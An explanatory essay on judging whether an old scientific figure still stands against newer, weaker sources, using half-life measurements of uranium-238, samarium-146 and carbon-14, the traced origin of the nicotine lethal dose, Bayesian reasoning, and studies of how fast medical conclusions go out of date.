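# Weighing an old scientific figure that still stands against newer, weaker sources

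## What the choice is and which terms it needs

Two sources often give different numbers for the same quantity, and anyone who must give a single answer has to decide how far to trust each. The choice is easy when the newer source is also the better one, but harder when a careful measurement from decades ago conflicts with a recent page that gives little evidence. AI assistants often face the harder case because a web search returns old and new laboratory reports, textbooks, news items and shop pages together. Here, a *figure* is a number reported as the result of a measurement or study, such as a half-life, a dose or a rate. A *weak source* offers little or no sound evidence for its claim, whatever its date.

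Suppose someone asks an assistant for the half-life of uranium-238, the time it takes for half of a sample to decay. The assistant's search returns two documents. One is *238U*, a technical evaluation by Chisté and Bé (2005), who recommend 4.468 billion years based on a single laboratory measurement from 1971. The other, invented for this example, is a web page from this year that gives 4.51 billion years with no explanation of how it was measured.

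The newer page gives the older number. Chisté and Bé list eight measurements made between 1932 and 1971, and two of them, from 1941 and 1955, gave 4.51. The evaluators set both aside because of the experimental method. Both teams counted alpha particles from natural uranium, which also contains uranium-234, another alpha emitter. Calculating a half-life from such counts requires an assumption about how much uranium-234 is present, and the 1955 result is 4.51 or 4.46 depending on that assumption. The 1971 team avoided most of this problem by using highly enriched uranium-238. A number may be much older than the page it appears on, and in this case specialists had examined the number and declined to use it.

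### Old and outdated

Calling an old figure outdated is a judgment that it is no longer correct for the question someone is asking now. The 1971 half-life is old but, as far as anyone knows, not outdated. A Macmillan textbook gives students a useful test, which is to ask whether changing circumstances have made a claim doubtful or false since its author made it. This test identifies figures that used to be right but misses those that were wrong from the beginning.

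A figure is *superseded* when the field has accepted something in its place. This can happen in four ways.

**A better measurement.** Researchers who date the early solar system used to put the half-life of iron-60 at 1.49 ± 0.27 million years. Amelin and Yin (2025), in *Recent progress and future prospects of the early solar system chronology*, list three later measurements of 2.50, 2.62 and 2.69 million years. Combined with old estimates of how much iron-60 there had been, the old half-life made the isotope look like the second-largest source of heat in the young solar system. Both figures have since changed, and iron-60 now seems a less important one.

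**A discovered error.** Nobody can wait for half of a long-lived sample to decay, so experimenters count the atoms in it (N), count the decays per second (A), and calculate

half-life = ln 2 × N / A.

*The 146Sm half-life re-measured* (Chiera, Sprung and colleagues, 2024) did this for samarium-146 and found 5.924 × 10¹⁴ atoms and 0.1416 decays per second in each gram of solution, which gives a half-life of about 92 million years. Any error in N causes a proportional error in the half-life. An international team made such an error in 2012 (Johnson-Groh, 2025, *Measuring the Elusive Half-Life of Samarium-146*). Their sample was too small to count the atoms directly, so they diluted it with samarium-147, but something went wrong when they measured the dilution. They published a half-life of 68 million years and retracted it in 2023.

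*Drift* is a change in a quantity itself rather than in its measurement. The register of known meteorites held 45,458 entries in April 2013 and 76,909 in December 2024, by Amelin and Yin's count. The 2013 total was correct at the time. The half-life of uranium-238 has almost no drift, which is one reason the age of the published figure matters so little.

**A change of definition or unit** can make an old figure misleading even when the thing it describes hasn't changed. The number of planets fell from nine to eight in 2006 because astronomers adopted a definition that excluded Pluto. An old radiation dose in rads is a hundred times too large if someone reads it as a dose in grays.

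A later review can also keep an old figure but change its uncertainty. Chisté and Bé kept the 1971 half-life for uranium-238 but doubled its uncertainty, from about 0.0024 to 0.005 billion years, to allow for systematic errors left out of the original estimate. An assistant that quotes the original paper gives the correct half-life but understates the uncertainty.

### Why an old figure may still stand

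Other figures stay in use because nobody has replaced them. This might happen for several reasons, only one of which is evidence that the figure is right.

The good reason for an old figure to stand is that other people repeated the work and got the same answer. The half-life of hafnium-182 used to be given as 9 ± 2 million years. A later measurement, which Amelin and Yin also list, gave 8.90 ± 0.09 million years. The newer value supersedes the older one, but dates already calculated with the old value hold up within their errors. The half-life of uranium-238 has a little of this support too. In *New measurement of the 238U decay constant*, Parsons-Davis and colleagues (2018) used a quite different method, measuring how fast thorium-234 builds up in purified uranium. Their preliminary result agreed with the 1971 value within an uncertainty of 0.462%, which is about half the gap between 4.468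 and 4.51 billion years. They also remark that only one published value is in wide use, so a great deal of geology depends on one experiment.

An old figure sometimes still stands because nobody has measured it again. For seventy years, the half-life of thorium-234, 24.10 days, was based on a measurement from 1948. Chisté and Bé found only two earlier measurements, and the better one had an uncertainty eight times as large. Parsons-Davis and colleagues had to measure the half-life again for their own experiment. The lack of a challenge for seventy years does not show that the old number is excellent, though it may well be.

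Researchers cannot repeat some measurements and should not repeat others. No ethics committee would let a laboratory give volunteers rising doses of a poison to find out which one kills, so estimates of the lethal dose for humans have to come from accidents, suicides and inference.

Some figures also go unchecked because they matter too little for anyone to remeasure them. Roughly one uranium-238 decay in a thousand produces an alpha particle of a particular low energy. The evaluators' table lists a measurement of that fraction from 1959 and no other until 2000. The evaluators give no reason for the gap, but probably few people needed a better value. To someone reading the tables, such a figure looks the same as a well-confirmed one, because both stay there for decades without dispute.

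### What a model remembers and what it retrieves

A language model can get a number from *parametric memory* or from *retrieval*. Parametric memory is what researchers call the facts stored in the model's internal weights. Training adjusts these weights to predict a very large body of text, and many of the facts in that text end up stored in them. This memory mixes pages from many years and ends at the date when the training text ends. In retrieval, software fetches documents from the web or a database and puts them into the model's input before it answers.

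*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses a taxonomy with three kinds of conflict. Retrieved text can contradict the model's memory, one retrieved document can contradict another, and the model's memory can contradict itself, so that the model gives different answers when a question is reworded. The uranium question could involve all three at once, since 4.468 probably appeared many times in the model's training data and 4.51 may have appeared too.

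Outdated memory, which retrieval can help correct, explains only some of a model's outdated answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that hold both an earlier fact and its replacement, such as two successive chief executives of one company, and often give the earlier one when asked who has the job now. Because the newer fact is already in the weights, the error lies in which fact the model produces.

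But retrieval can also cause errors. In June 2026 the Polish technology site Spider's Web reported, in *Chatbot uznał, że Donald Trump nie żyje*, that internet users had fed a chatbot so much false material as a joke that it began telling people the US president had died. The false material was very recent. *Recency bias* is a preference for newer material when its content does not justify the preference, and both people and models can have it.

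### Why neither simple rule works

Many students learn roughly to take the newest source. Glasgow Caledonian University's *Evaluating sources guide* sets a general limit of ten years, and five for research articles in the health and life sciences. Lumen Learning's *Timely Sources* is stricter about the physical sciences, where it treats articles as usually outdated within a year or two. By that rule, the uranium half-life would have been outdated by about 1973. The Glasgow guide justifies its limits by changes in practice, legislation and technology, which are good reasons to distrust an old page on drug dosing or tax but have very little to do with a decay constant. Macmillan's more careful advice is to prefer the recent source only when the two are equally credible.

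Samarium-146 shows how taking the newest value can go wrong. For about a decade, the newest laboratory value for its half-life was 68 million years, while the older value was 103 million. The newer number contained a mistake, and its authors later withdrew it. Chiera and colleagues point out that ruling out one of two rival values does not prove the other accurate, and their own result, 92.0 ± 2.6 million years, falls between them. Another recent measurement gives 85.8 million. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistent Microscopic Description of the 146Sm Half-Life for Early Solar System Chronology*, judge that no single value is currently free of controversy, and note that 85.8 and 103 are too far apart for their stated errors to explain. An assistant that simply took the newest value would now use their theoretical calculation from November 2026, 75.1 million years, which is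 closer to the retracted number than to any measurement still in contention.

Caulfield and Conlin, who write for students about how to read research, object to the idea behind the rule. They argue that each new study adds some weight to one side of a question, some much more than others, but that new studies do not generally replace old ones.

Taking the most authoritative source is less safe than it sounds. For decades, standard textbooks, databases and safety sheets put the lethal dose of nicotine for an adult at 60 milligrams or less, about the content of five cigarettes. In *How much nicotine kills a human?*, Mayer (2013) looked for the measurement behind this figure. A page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited a paper on mice and rats that does not mention human toxicity. Other references led from one textbook to another and finally, in 1906, to Rudolf Kobert,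 an eminent German toxicologist who had guessed the dose from self-experiments of the mid-nineteenth century. The experimenters had described fainting and seizures after taking 1 to 4 milligrams, but doses that small do not cause those symptoms.

Mayer worked from fatal poisonings instead. The lowest blood nicotine levels in people who died were about twenty times what 60 milligrams would produce, so he estimated the smallest lethal dose at 0.5 to 1 gram. The estimate is rough, partly because nicotine in the blood falls quickly after death, but it fits the many cases of people surviving far more than 60 milligrams. Safety databases still listed the 60-milligram figure in 2020, according to the review *Cardiovascular, carcinogenic and reproductive effects of nicotine exposure*. By 2026, the case report *Acute Nicotine Poisoning From Nicotine Pouch Use in Adolescents* described the old range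 as strongly challenged, though it gives Kobert's book a different title from the one in Mayer's references.

Using both rules together doesn't solve the problem either. They conflict for nicotine, where the newer article was right and the official pages were wrong. They agree for samarium, but the 2012 article they favor, which was newer and appeared in *Science*, was wrong. A date and a publisher's name are quick to check and carry some information, but neither is evidence for the number. Finding that evidence requires tracing the number's *provenance*, the chain of citations from the page back to the measurement on which the figure rests. The chain for the 4.468 billion years is short and ends in a laboratory measurement, whereas the long chain for the 60-milligram dose led to almost no evidence.

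### The steps

A better procedure has five steps. The first is to check the old figure's standing, because if the field has already replaced it, there is no point in weighing it against a web page.

1. **Check standing.** Find out whether a better measurement, a correction, drift or a new definition has superseded the old figure, and if not, why it still stands.
2. **Estimate the rate of change.** Ask how quickly claims of this kind go out of date, which one can express as the *half-life of a class of claims*, the time after which the field no longer accepts half of them.
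3. **Judge the evidence.** Trace each number to its origin, rate what is there with the help of an *evidence hierarchy* (a ranking of study types or bodies of evidence by how far one can trust them), and check for a *promotional source*, whose publisher gains if the reader believes the claim.
4. **Combine.** Let each source move the answer in proportion to its evidence, so that a page with no method behind its number moves it hardly at all.
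5. **State the answer.** Give the figure with its date, its uncertainty and any live dispute, at a level of confidence that matches how often such answers turn out to be right, which is what *calibration* means.

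## Checking whether the old figure still stands

Whether an old figure still stands is mostly a matter of public record, and a handful of searches will usually settle it.

### Trace the number to its first measurement

The reader traces the figure back through its citations to the original measurement. At each step, the reader checks that the cited work contains the number and gives it for the same species and route into the body, in the same unit.

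The 60-milligram lethal dose of nicotine fails these checks at the first citation. The US government page that Mayer examined cites only a study of mice and rats and a 1949 paper that has no data to support the dose.

Caveats also tend to disappear along a chain of citations. Kobert, whose 1906 textbook is the start of this chain, wrote that the lethal dose was hard to determine because nicotine breaks down in air and usually contains some water. He reasoned that the dose was surely no higher than 60 milligrams, since 2 to 4 milligrams had made several experimenters severely ill. He inferred this upper limit from symptoms, and nobody in his evidence had died. Later authors stated the figure as fact or gave a range of 30 to 60 milligrams. A 2010 dental review, *Nicotine and periodontal tissues*, gives the dose as "probably about 60 mg", which keeps a little of the doubt but omits the reasons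 for it.

Tracing can also turn up evidence that the first author left out. Kobert named the pharmacologist Wilhelm Reil among the self-experimenters but did not mention that Reil had swallowed up to about 7.5 milligrams and noticed only very mild symptoms. That dose was nearly twice the largest one that supposedly caused seizures in the others.

Mayer needed separate evidence that the number was wrong, because a chain of citations ending in a guess does not prove it. Sixty milligrams in an adult implies a median lethal dose, which kills half of those who take it, of about 0.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The measured values are 3.3 for mice and more than 50 for rats. In later experiments, volunteers who received 5 milligrams into a vein, which Mayer equates to 25 by mouth, had little more than coughing and nausea. One person survived a suicide attempt with 4 grams, though vomiting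 removed much of it.

The textbooks that copied Kobert add nothing to the evidence behind his figure. If a chain of citations runs in a circle or ends at a page that cites nothing, the reader should record the number's origin as unknown and trust the number only as far as the last author in the chain is competent.

### Look for corrections and retractions

The publisher's page for an article is the best place to look for a correction, since copies on other sites may not mention it. Searching for the title with the word "retraction" or "erratum" can also help.

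The reason for a retraction affects how much of the paper can still be trusted. Michael Paul, a member of the team that retracted the 2012 half-life for samarium-146, explained in *Comments by Michael Paul to Retraction Watch* (2023) that the result combined three measurements: the alpha activity of samarium-146 relative to samarium-147, the ratio of their atoms, and how much the team had diluted the sample between those two steps. The team could not explain why the dilution measurement, made by a widely used method, had gone wrong, but the atom ratios were unaffected. Invented data would have cast doubt on everything in the paper, and probably on the team's other papers.

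The published data were enough to reveal the mistake from the start. Samarium-147 has a well-known half-life, so its alpha activity alone shows how much of it a sample contains. This gives a second way to calculate the dilution ratio, and the two results disagree. An outside group that asked to remain anonymous noticed this from the article and its supplement. Paul called it "utterly surprising" that co-authors, reviewers and readers had all missed it until then.

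Paul thought only a new measurement could correct the 2012 value, so the older figure of 103 million years regained its standing in 2023 without any new evidence.

### Read the later papers that cite it

Doubts usually appear in other people's papers long before anyone issues a correction. According to Paul, geologists who used samarium to date the early Earth compared results from both half-lives, found that the shorter one led to inconsistencies, and kept using the longer. *Uniquely precise*, a news article from the Paul Scherrer Institute, reports that a group of experts had recommended using the two values side by side, which made the dates of some moon rocks differ by 90 million years. In 2020 a comparative study concluded that nobody could endorse a consensus value. An assistant checking in 2021 would have found no retraction, but could have learned of the dispute from the citing papers.

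Most papers that cite the figure don't help check it, because they only repeat it in an introduction. The useful ones either measure the quantity again or use the figure in a calculation that would give a visibly wrong result if the figure were wrong. Samarium dating is one such calculation, because its dates can be compared with those from other methods on the same rocks.

Doubts raised in research papers do not always reach reference works. Mayer found that researchers had pointed out in 1995 and again in 2005 that the 60-milligram figure did not match real poisonings. The title of the later paper asks whether adults ever die from eating cigarettes. Databases and safety sheets kept giving the old dose. For such a figure, spending ten minutes with the specialist papers is more useful than checking more safety sheets.

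### Find the official compilation

Many fields have a body that collects every measurement of a quantity, discards the poor ones and recommends a value. Where a good compilation exists, its editors have already done most of the work described above. In its guidelines for half-lives, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks evaluators to state which data they accepted and rejected and what numerical method they used, so that a reader can check the result.

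Carbon-14, the isotope used in radiocarbon dating, shows why this helps. A search for its half-life brings up at least three figures. Purdue University's *Carbon-14 (14C)* gives 5,730 years. *AMS Methodology*, an explainer from the commercial dating laboratory Beta Analytic, gives 5,568 years. *Adopted Levels, Gammas* (Ajzenberg-Selove, Kelley and Nesaraja, 1991), the entry in the evaluated nuclear data file at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, gives 5,700 ± 30 years.

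Only the last of these comes with its working. The value is a weighted average of five results, in which each result counts in proportion to one over the square of its uncertainty:

| Year of publication | Half-life (years) | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 5,780 ± 65 | 9% |
| 1962 | 5,680 ± 40 | 23% |
| 1964 | 5,745 ± 50 | 15% |
| 1968 | 5,660 ± 30 | 41% |
| 1968 and 1972 | 5,736 ± 56 | 12% |

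The average is 5,697, which rounds to 5,700. The five results scatter about as much as their stated errors predict, which is a good sign. The calculated uncertainty of the average is about 19 years, but the file gives 30, the same as the most precise single result. This caution seems reasonable. Pommé (2015) warns in *The uncertainty of the half-life* that experimenters commonly underestimate their errors and that evaluators have to work with poorly documented measurements.

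The entry also lists eleven earlier results, from 4,700 to 7,200 years, which the evaluators left out because their uncertainties were large and methods later improved. Another evaluation, from 1990, took a plain average of eight values and got 5,715 ± 30 years. The two evaluations agree within their errors. Specialists still use the lower value. *The Half-Life of 14C* (Kutschera, 2019) gives 5,700 ± 30 years.

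The recommended value is no longer 5,730, but that figure is only half a percent higher than 5,700, and the two overlap within their uncertainties. Using it won't cause a student any problems. The 2.3% difference between 5,568 and 5,700 is more serious.

Compilations also have gaps. The IAEA guidelines note that some half-life measurements appear in journals of geochemistry or health physics, where the bibliographic database that nuclear evaluators rely on can miss them. Anyone who checks a compilation should find out when its editors last searched the literature and look for newer measurements.

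### Date the measurement, not the page

The carbon-14 entry carries several dates. Its heading lists an update in July 1990, a specialist evaluated the half-life in 1998, and the entry cites a 2012 source for a different property of the nucleus. The half-life measurements were published between 1961 and 1972. Of these dates, the ones that matter to a reader are those of the measurements, which show which methods the experimenters had, and that of the evaluation, which shows how recently someone looked for better results. The date when a web server generated the page shows neither of these things.

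Willard Libby, who developed radiocarbon dating, gave the still older figure of 5,568 years around 1950, with an uncertainty of 30 years. His figure is 132 years below the current value, more than four times that uncertainty.

By 1962 laboratories had three new measurements with a mean of 5,730 ± 40 years. Specialists who met in Cambridge that year accepted this as the best value available but decided to keep calculating dates with Libby's. An *Editorial Statement* in the journal *Radiocarbon* explained the decision and rounded Libby's value to 5,570. Keeping the old value allowed time to study the half-life and other uncertainties before anyone republished all the existing dates, and readers could convert a published date to the better value by multiplying it by 1.03. The editors repeated the statement in a later volume.

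The temporary arrangement became permanent. Stuiver and Polach (1977), in *Reporting of 14C Data*, set out the rules for what they call a conventional radiocarbon age:

age = −8033 × ln (activity of the sample / activity of the standard)

The number 8,033 is 5,568 divided by ln 2. A sample with half the activity of the standard therefore has a conventional age of 5,568 years, whatever the true half-life is. The same paper uses 8,267, which is 5,730 divided by ln 2, to correct for decay between the year a sample grew and the year it was measured. Each half-life is correct for its purpose. Stuiver and Polach also tell laboratories to leave the error in the half-life out of the uncertainty they report.

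Laboratories convert conventional radiocarbon ages into calendar years with a calibration curve, which relies on tree rings and other samples of known age. The curve uses the same 5,568-year half-life as the conventional ages, so the error in that figure cancels.

The figure of 5,568 years has been superseded as a measure of how fast carbon-14 decays, but it is still the constant used to define a conventional age, so a laboratory report from this year can correctly contain this number from around 1950. Beta Analytic's undated explainer blurs the two uses. It describes half the carbon-14 as gone after 5,568 years, then adds that this value became known as the Libby half-life. An assistant that took the number from such a page because the page looked recent would replace a carefully evaluated figure with one that specialists had improved on in 1962.

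### Count independent repetitions

How many times researchers have remeasured a quantity is far more informative than how many papers cite the figure, which shows how many people found it useful. Repeat measurements can be surprisingly few. The samarium half-life of 103 million years came from two measurements, one in 1966 and one in 1987, according to Physics Today's *Time to reset isotopic clocks*. *On some unsettled half-lives of AMS radionuclides* (2025) discusses seven isotopes that researchers detect by counting atoms in an accelerator. Measurements of some of these isotopes disagree by more than their stated errors. Others have not been measured for more than fifty years, and some of those were measured only once.

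Using a figure tests it only if a wrong value would cause a problem that users could notice. In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured the half-life of polonium-209 and found it about 25% longer than the value in use for decades (Boutin, 2014, *Polonium's most stable isotope gets revised half-life measurement*). Scientists who date sediment from lakes and oceans often add this isotope to their samples as a tracer, but that use had not exposed the error.

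Repetitions also need to be independent, because laboratories that share a flaw will agree on the wrong answer. *Half-lives of 185Os and 103Ru and impact of dead-time correction* (2026) examines one such flaw. After each count, a radiation detector needs a moment to recover, called its dead time, and misses any decay that happens during it. A fresh sample decays quickly, so the detector misses many counts at first and fewer as the sample weakens. The count rate then appears to fall too slowly, and the half-life comes out too long. The team recorded 93 daily measurements of osmium-185 and ruthenium-103 and analyzed them with and without a correction for dead time. The uncorrected data gave a half-life close to an older published one. If three laboratories had all omitted the correction, their agreement would have been little better evidence than a single result.

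All five carbon-14 results come from measuring the number of decays per second in a known amount of carbon-14, so a mistake common to that approach would have affected every one of them. They still look safer than a single result, since different teams obtained them over about a decade, but a result from a quite different method would add more confidence than a sixth of the same kind.

### When survival is evidence

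How strongly a figure's long survival suggests that it is sound depends on how likely anyone was to notice a mistake, and a short calculation makes this relationship exact.

Let p be the chance that the figure was right when its authors published it. Let d be the chance that, if it was wrong, somebody would have caught the error by now. Assume also that the field never replaces a correct figure by mistake. A right figure then stands for certain, and a wrong one stands with chance 1 − d. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

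chance that the figure is right, given that it stands = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Of 100 figures with p = 0.8, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If d is 0.9, the field catches 18 of the wrong ones, so 80 of the 82 figures that still stand are right, a proportion of 0.98. If d is 0.1, the field catches only 2, so 80 of the remaining 98 are right, a proportion of 0.82. In the second case, knowing that a figure still stands barely raises the probability that it is right above the initial 0.8.

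The formula does not include time, which matters only because it gives people opportunities to find a mistake. If each of three independent tests has an even chance of exposing an error, d is 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. If no one has tested the figure, d is zero, even after a century.

Nobody can look up p or d for a particular figure, so both have to be estimated. A reader of Kobert's paragraph might reasonably give a lethal dose inferred from fainting and seizures a p of 0.3. Doctors saw many nicotine poisonings over the following century, but hardly anyone compared those cases with the textbook dose, so d should be low. If d is 0.1, the formula gives 0.32, which means a hundred years in the textbooks should have raised confidence in the 60-milligram figure by about two percentage points.

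The samarium paper shows the risk of setting d too high just because the data are public. Specialists read it closely and many disliked its result, yet nobody noticed the inconsistency for about ten years.

Both p and d also depend on how precise the figure must be to count as right for the question at hand. An error of 25% is normally much more likely to be caught than one of 1%. Libby's half-life was good enough to show that a piece of wood was thousands of years old, but laboratories needed several better measurements to find that the half-life was 2% too short.

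The assumption that nobody replaces a correct figure can fail as well. The samarium value of 103 million years lost ground for a decade to a rival that contained a mistake. If w is the chance that the field wrongly discards a right figure, the formula becomes

p(1 − w) / (p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.9, a w of 0.1 lowers the result only from 0.98 to 0.97. When d is also 0.1, the result is exactly 0.8, the same as p, because if a field discards right and wrong figures equally often, a figure's survival is no evidence that it is right.

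### How medicine makes the check routine

Doctors act on summaries of research, so medicine has had to decide formally when to recheck them. The usual summary is a systematic review, which gathers the relevant studies on one question by a stated method and assesses them together. Cochrane, an international organization that has published thousands of these reviews, first planned to update each one whenever new evidence appeared. It then tried updating them every two years, and later settled for updating them according to need and priority.

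*When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) sets out a consensus and a checklist from a panel that met in Canada in 2014. The procedure has three steps.

1. **Is the review still worth having?** The question must still matter to somebody, and the original review must have used sound methods. People still ask whether vitamin C prevents colds, although 29 trials found little or no effect. A review of two rehydration solutions for children with diarrhea no longer needs attention, because the World Health Organization recommended the better one and countries everywhere accepted it.
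2. **Is there anything new?** This covers new studies, new methods of analysis and new facts about old studies. One paper with longer follow-up of a chemotherapy trial left the results much as they were, but it revealed enough about how the researchers had run the trial to change the rating for several outcomes from an unknown risk of bias to a high one. If a journal has retracted a study, the reviewers should find out why. They should remove invented data from the analysis and consider whether to drop the same author's other work.
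3. **Would it change the findings or their credibility?** A trial of deworming in two million children confirmed what the existing review had concluded. The reviewers added it anyway, because readers would not have trusted a review that left it out.

The Ottawa and RAND methods are shortcuts for the second and third steps. In the Ottawa method, a reviewer takes the three largest and three most recent trials from the old review, uses them to search for newer ones, and checks whether the new results would change the size or statistical significance of the effect. In the RAND method, a reviewer searches five major journals, checks the US drug regulator's website, and asks experts for their opinions. Both methods are quick but miss some trials. Overall, the panel thought that mechanical rules do not work and that each review needs its own decision.

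The check can have more than two outcomes. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* uses four labels and applies them to each conclusion separately, because one part of a review can go out of date while the rest remains current.

| Label | When reviewers use it | Conclusions, out of 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid | They find no new evidence, or only evidence that agrees, and every expert who replies considers the conclusion valid | 85 |
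| Possibly out of date | Some new evidence might change the conclusion, or a minority of the experts think so | 27 |
| Probably out of date | Substantial new evidence might change it, or a majority of the experts think so | 7 |
| Out of date | New evidence has overturned it or made it irrelevant, for example when a drug has left the market | 8 |

More than a quarter of the conclusions were neither clearly sound nor clearly out of date, which shows how useful the middle labels are. An assistant could use the same labels for a single figure. From 2012 onward, "possibly out of date" would have suited the samarium half-life of 103 million years, and a user would have learned far more from that label than from either rival number alone.

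Cochrane's editors can also class a review as no longer requiring an update, and such a review is often called stable. The best reason for doing this is that the evidence is already so strong that nobody expects new studies to change the answer. Garner and colleagues note that conclusions with a high certainty rating are, by definition, less likely to change. A review that is stable for this reason is like a well-repeated measurement, and its age is no reason to distrust it. But editors also stop updating a review when the treatment has fallen out of use, so a reader needs to know which reason applied.

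A missing update doesn't show whether a review is settled or neglected. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 Cochrane abstracts and found 12,122 reviews that had never been updated, which must include some of each. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, the verdict had changed on 512, most often from too little information to a definite answer. They put these 512 questions to eight language models released between 2023 and January 2025, with no documents to consult, and the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. One likely reason is that older reviews have had longer to spread across the web. In one model's public training text, the earliest reviews appeared most often. A model may readily produce a number simply because people have copied it for a long time, as they did with the 60 milligrams.

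Calling a finding stable is a prediction, and it can turn out wrong even when it was justified. Specialists considered the benefit to babies of giving steroids to women in preterm labor so well established that no more trials were needed. In 2015 a large trial in low- and middle-income countries found that promoting the treatment increased newborn deaths. The earlier results could still be correct for the patients studied, but the conclusion no longer held everywhere.

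## How fast different kinds of claim go out of date

Sometimes a search of the record finds no correction or newer measurement, but also no sign that anyone has looked. The reader then has to estimate how likely it is that something has changed unnoticed, which depends on the kind of claim. Researchers have tried to measure how fast medical conclusions, treatment guidelines and values of physical constants go out of date. Their estimates range from about one year to two centuries, mostly because they counted different things.

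### The half-life calculation

If a field drops the same fraction of its surviving claims every year, the claims decay as a radioactive sample does:

share still accepted after t years = 0.5^(t / T)

If a class of claims has a half-life of T years, a fraction 1 − 0.5^(1/T) of the surviving claims goes out of date each year. With a half-life of 45 years, that is about 1.5% a year, so 73% of claims survive for 20 years, 54% for 40 and 46% for 50.

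An atom is no more likely to decay because it is old. Claims may behave differently, so the formula is only a starting point.

### Conclusions of single papers

The best-known half-life comes from liver medicine. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) collected 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis from 1945 to 1999. Some were randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and some were meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. The team copied one main conclusion from each abstract and modernized outdated terms. Six liver specialists then judged the conclusions in random order, without knowing the period, journal, authors or method. They marked each conclusion as still true, obsolete but not false, or false, and three of the six votes were normally enough to decide.

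In 2000 the panel judged 285 conclusions true (60%), 91 obsolete (19%) and 98 false (21%). The half-life was 45 years, counting both obsolete and false conclusions as failures. It would be a good deal longer if only false conclusions counted.

Conclusions seemed to hold up for two decades and then fail quickly. About 85% lasted 20 years, more than the 73% that the formula gives. According to Clough (2002), in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*, only 26% were left at 50 years, compared with the formula's 46%.

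Much of this pattern may come from how the team dated the failures. The first analysis treated every conclusion the panel rejected as having lasted until 2000, so a conclusion from 1950 that was already wrong by 1955 still scored 50 years. This rule understates early losses and overstates late ones.

It probably also explains the most surprising result, that only 57% of conclusions from meta-analyses lasted 20 years, against 85% for randomized trials and 87% for other studies. The sample had no meta-analyses from before 1980, so any that failed were recorded as failing within about 20 years, while an older paper could fail just as early and be recorded as lasting 40 or 50 years.

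After critics pointed out the dating problem, Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, estimated the year in which each conclusion had failed. The gap disappeared when they did this. Survival at 25 years was 87% for meta-analyses, 92% for randomized trials and 87% for the rest, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. People still cite the 2002 result as a reason to doubt meta-analyses, but the 2010 figures don't support this.

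In the 2010 numbers, the overall survival rate is 85% at 20 years, yet the rate for each of the three kinds of study is at least 87% at 25 years. Survival cannot rise with time, so the two results presumably come from different calculations. It seems safer to read the half-life as "several decades" than as exactly 45 years.

The follow-up also directly tests the formula. In 2009 a panel of five, two of them new, reviewed the old verdicts. With a 45-year half-life, about 37 of the 285 true conclusions would have failed in those nine years. Only three did, and the panel reclassified two rejected conclusions as true. This may be partly because the panel started from the earlier verdicts and needed three votes to change one.

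Two other results bear on which conclusions last:

- **Negative conclusions**, such as "this drug does not help", had a 50-year survival rate of 72%, against 40% for positive ones. Poynard and colleagues explain this by the argument that most published findings are false, which would make a finding of no effect more likely to be right. Obsolescence must matter too. The panel called 25% of positive conclusions obsolete but only 2% of negative ones, and a better drug makes an old success obsolete without affecting an old failure.
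- **The author's reputation** made no clear difference. The team measured it with the h-index, the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. Conclusions by first authors above the median had a 50-year survival rate of 50%, and the others 46%.

### Two puzzling half-lives in surgery

Surgery also has an estimated half-life of 45 years. The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* describes 1997 work by John Hall and Cameron Platell, who based that estimate on abstracts from a surgical journal from 1935 to 1994. They also estimated that surgical statements lose truth at 0.75% a year.

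These two numbers are inconsistent under steady decay, because a yearly loss of 0.75% gives a half-life of 92 years, about twice the quoted value. A straight line that starts at 100% and falls by 0.75 percentage points a year doesn't match either, since it reaches 50% after 67 years. The numbers agree if the line starts at about 84%, which would mean surgeons reject roughly one in six conclusions even in the newest papers. This is a guess about the method, but a later study makes it more plausible.

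For *Half-life of surgical truth in general surgery* (2021), James, Smith and colleagues took articles at five-year intervals from the *British Journal of Surgery*, starting with its first year, 1913. They reduced 293 of them to one statement each and asked 15 senior surgeons whether the statements were true. The surgeons judged 137 (47%) to be true. The share judged true fell by 0.25 percentage points for each year of an article's age, and the team divided 50 by 0.25 to get a half-life of 200 years.

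A half-life of 200 years is hard to reconcile with a panel that rejected more than half of the statements, none of them much over a century old. The team's trend line explains the mismatch. They extend it back to 1769 and forward to 2176, apparently the years in which acceptance reaches 0% and 100%. On that line, the surgeons would accept only about 62% of brand-new statements, so much of the rejection has nothing to do with age. Acceptance passes 50% for articles from about 1972, which makes the half-life in the ordinary sense about 50 years, close to the older estimate. Individual surgeons also differed widely, accepting from 36% to 64% of the statements.

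Figures for the half-life of knowledge need tracing to their source like any others. *The Rheumatologist* gives the half-life of an engineering degree as 35 years in the 1920s and about five years now, but does not explain how anyone measured it.

### Reviews of many studies

Systematic reviews appear to age much faster than single papers. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) covers 100 reviews from the years 1995 to 2005, each of which pooled trials of a drug, device or procedure. The researchers looked for later trials and checked whether they gave a signal that the review needed an update. Any of these counted as a signal:

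- The effect on a main outcome, or on deaths, gained or lost statistical significance.
- The size of such an effect changed by at least 50%.
- New work described the treatment's effectiveness very differently, revealed a new harm, or added a caveat that would affect decisions about patients.

Half of the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years, and 23% had one within two years. A steady half-life of 5.5 years would give 22% at two years, so the formula fits well here. Signals came 2.7 times as fast for reviews about the heart and blood vessels, and about twice as fast where the original trials' results had disagreed.

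Seven of the reviews already had a signal on the day they came out. The typical delay between the last literature search and indexing was 1.4 years in this group. Within a year of publication, 15% of reviews had a signal, compared with only 4% within a year of the end of the search. A review's age is therefore the time since its last search, which is often a year or two longer than the publication date suggests.

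### Why 5.5 years and 45 years do not conflict

A signal for updating means that important new evidence exists, but the conclusion may still be true. Suppose a review finds that a drug prevents 20% of strokes, and later trials raise the estimate to 30%. That is an increase of half, which counts as a signal, but a panel of doctors would still say that the drug prevents strokes.

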